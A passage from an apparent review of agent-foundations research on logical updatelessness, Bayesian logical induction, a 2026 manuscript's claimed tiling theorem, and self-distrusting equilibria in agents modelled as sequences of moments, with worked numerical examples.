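The agent never changes its prior. In the first version, it acts as if it had updated on the tosses because its actions after them don't affect any other case. If an agent treated its computations the same way, it would normally rely on its later, better beliefs and fall back on the early ones only when it had a reason to. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to guarantee this.

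It is difficult to say what the agent observes when it thinks. A practice toss is a single event with a definite probability, whereas an hour's thought changes many beliefs at once. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's entire list of beliefs as the observation, so a policy assigns an action to every possible list. But on any given day a logical inductor prices only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that states all those prices is much longer than any of them. As a result, the agent has no meaningful probability that its prices tomorrow will match a particular list, and an updateless agent needs such probabilities to weigh one case against another.

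Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction, which Demski and colleagues describe from his unpublished work, is meant to supply them. A sentence counts as small if some trader trades it that day, and large otherwise. Small sentences keep their market prices, apart from rounding. Nobody trades the large ones yet, so a designer can reprice them without making the market exploitable. The new prices must satisfy two conditions. Given that tomorrow's price list will be Q, the agent's probability for φ must equal φ's price in Q. Today's price for φ must also equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by the probability of each list.

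Suppose φ has probability 0.6 today, and tomorrow's list will assign it either 0.8 or 0.2. The two possible lists must then have probabilities of two thirds and one third respectively, since ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.6. Tomorrow the agent learns which list is correct and revises its probability for φ by an ordinary Bayesian update.

The conditions are too weak by themselves, because they also allow an agent to be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, and so to give any change probability 0. Demski and colleagues suggest further constraints, such as requiring that the expectations of two quantities add up to the expectation of their sum, and that an agent that believes a general statement also believes its instances. They conjecture that some set of such constraints will allow a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0. An earlier attempt at logical updatelessness by Demski and Martín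 Soto produced a version of UDT that they consider unsatisfactory, and it did not yield a tiling theorem.

### A claim to have removed omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a 2026 web manuscript, claims such a theorem. It appeared on the personal site of a researcher who goes by Ed and says they work on alignment and quantitative finance while doing a doctorate in mathematics. There is no known review of the manuscript, so the only support for its theorems is their proofs.

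Faith in Joint Argmax is the assumption that an agent values its later choice at least as highly as the best particular action. The manuscript allows a gap between these two values and tries to show that the average gap vanishes as the agent learns. The agent faces the same pair of decisions in every round. Each pair of actions has a fixed true value, and the rewards average out to that value. The learning method comes from a 2023 theory by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, in which hypotheses recommend actions and promise rewards. The agent can't indefinitely ignore a hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate and whose promises hold up when tested. The agent's average reward therefore approaches the value of the best pair.

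This part of the argument is plausible, but an agent's average loss can tend to zero even if it never stops making errors. Suppose the agent loses 2 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing in the others. By round 1,024 it has made 11 errors, and its average loss is about 0.02. If one of its errors is a permanent rewrite, the later rounds that were supposed to outweigh it may never take place as planned.

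A more basic problem is that the manuscript's theorem on learning bounds how far the agent's actual choices fall short of the best pair, while Faith in Joint Argmax concerns what the agent expects of its choices. The agent in the earlier example was only 80 per cent sure it would later choose x, worth 7, over y, worth 5. Even if it chooses x every time and so loses nothing, it still undervalues the open choice by 0.4 and prefers to hard-code x. The manuscript has a separate condition requiring the agent's predictions to match what happens, which might solve this problem, but the proof about learning doesn't use it.

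The manuscript also values both hard-coding an action and leaving the choice open at the same round's prices. This avoids the comparison that makes trust difficult, because the agent never has to defer to a later self that has computed more. The manuscript acknowledges that if the successor had its own market, there would be two sets of prices and a central step would need rewriting. That case includes every successor built as a separate machine.

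The main theorem also needs assumptions about the problem, including that some action is best whatever the other decision is, and that the two decisions are independent in the agent's beliefs. An alternative version drops both assumptions but requires the agent to try every pair of actions infinitely often, at a frequency that falls towards zero. The agent can learn by testing look-alikes of self-modifying actions instead of rewriting itself. But it must still try every harmful pair, and an agent with only one chance can't learn this way, as the manuscript acknowledges.

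Finally, the manuscript claims that its conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. It argues that if rewards don't average out to the true values, the agent's choices must keep losing value. The earlier theorem establishes only the converse, that choices stop losing value if rewards do average out. An agent that happens to choose the best pair every time loses nothing by this measure, however misleading its rewards are.

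The manuscript still contains a useful account of how errors pass through Demski and colleagues' proof, and a result about average performance in a repeated problem. A designer should not cite it as proof that a computationally uncertain maximiser tiles.

### Distrust that never corrects itself

*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes how an agent can fail to learn to trust itself, even though repeatedly choosing well would give it evidence that it can be trusted. The post was written during a MATS research programme with Richard Ngo as mentor. Its example is Dean, who wants to be hard-working. He ought to go to bed early so that he can work well tomorrow, but he doesn't believe he will work hard tomorrow even if he is rested. He therefore stays up working, and does the same the next night.

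The post models an agent as a series of moments, each of which sees the history so far and picks one option from a finite set. All the moments have the same utility function and discount factor, so their goals do not conflict. Each also has beliefs about how its successors will respond to any history. The post calls the agent locally rational if every moment picks the option with the highest expected reward, given those beliefs.

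For an example with numbers, let the options be worth 0, 1 and 2 per step, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose every moment takes the option worth 1 as long as all earlier moments have done so, and that after any departure, every later moment takes 0 forever. A moment that knows this compares

keeping to the routine: 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

taking 2 once: 2 + 0 = 2.

The agent keeps to the routine at every moment and gets 10 when it could have had 20. Its beliefs about what it will do are completely accurate, so more evidence of the same kind will not change them.

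The trap depends on a threat that the later moments would have no reason to carry out. After a departure, if a moment's successors will take 0 whatever it does, it gets 2 by taking the best option and 0 by joining in the punishment. If every moment had to choose well after every possible history, not only the one that occurs, the routine would fail. The post accepts that such threats may not be credible, but it objects to simply excluding them, because people do sometimes carry out punishments that leave them worse off but that they would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

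The model shows that accurate predictions and a common goal aren't enough to end the distrust. It contains no learning, so it doesn't show how an agent would come to distrust itself, or how often this would happen. The post conjectures that a shared identity, such as thinking of oneself as a recovering alcoholic, could let the moments trust one another without working out each other's beliefs, but it doesn't prove this.

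A logical inductor's self-trust would not free such an agent from its routine either. Under the theorem, the agent defers to what it will later believe, and in this case it will still believe that keeping to the routine was the best it could do.
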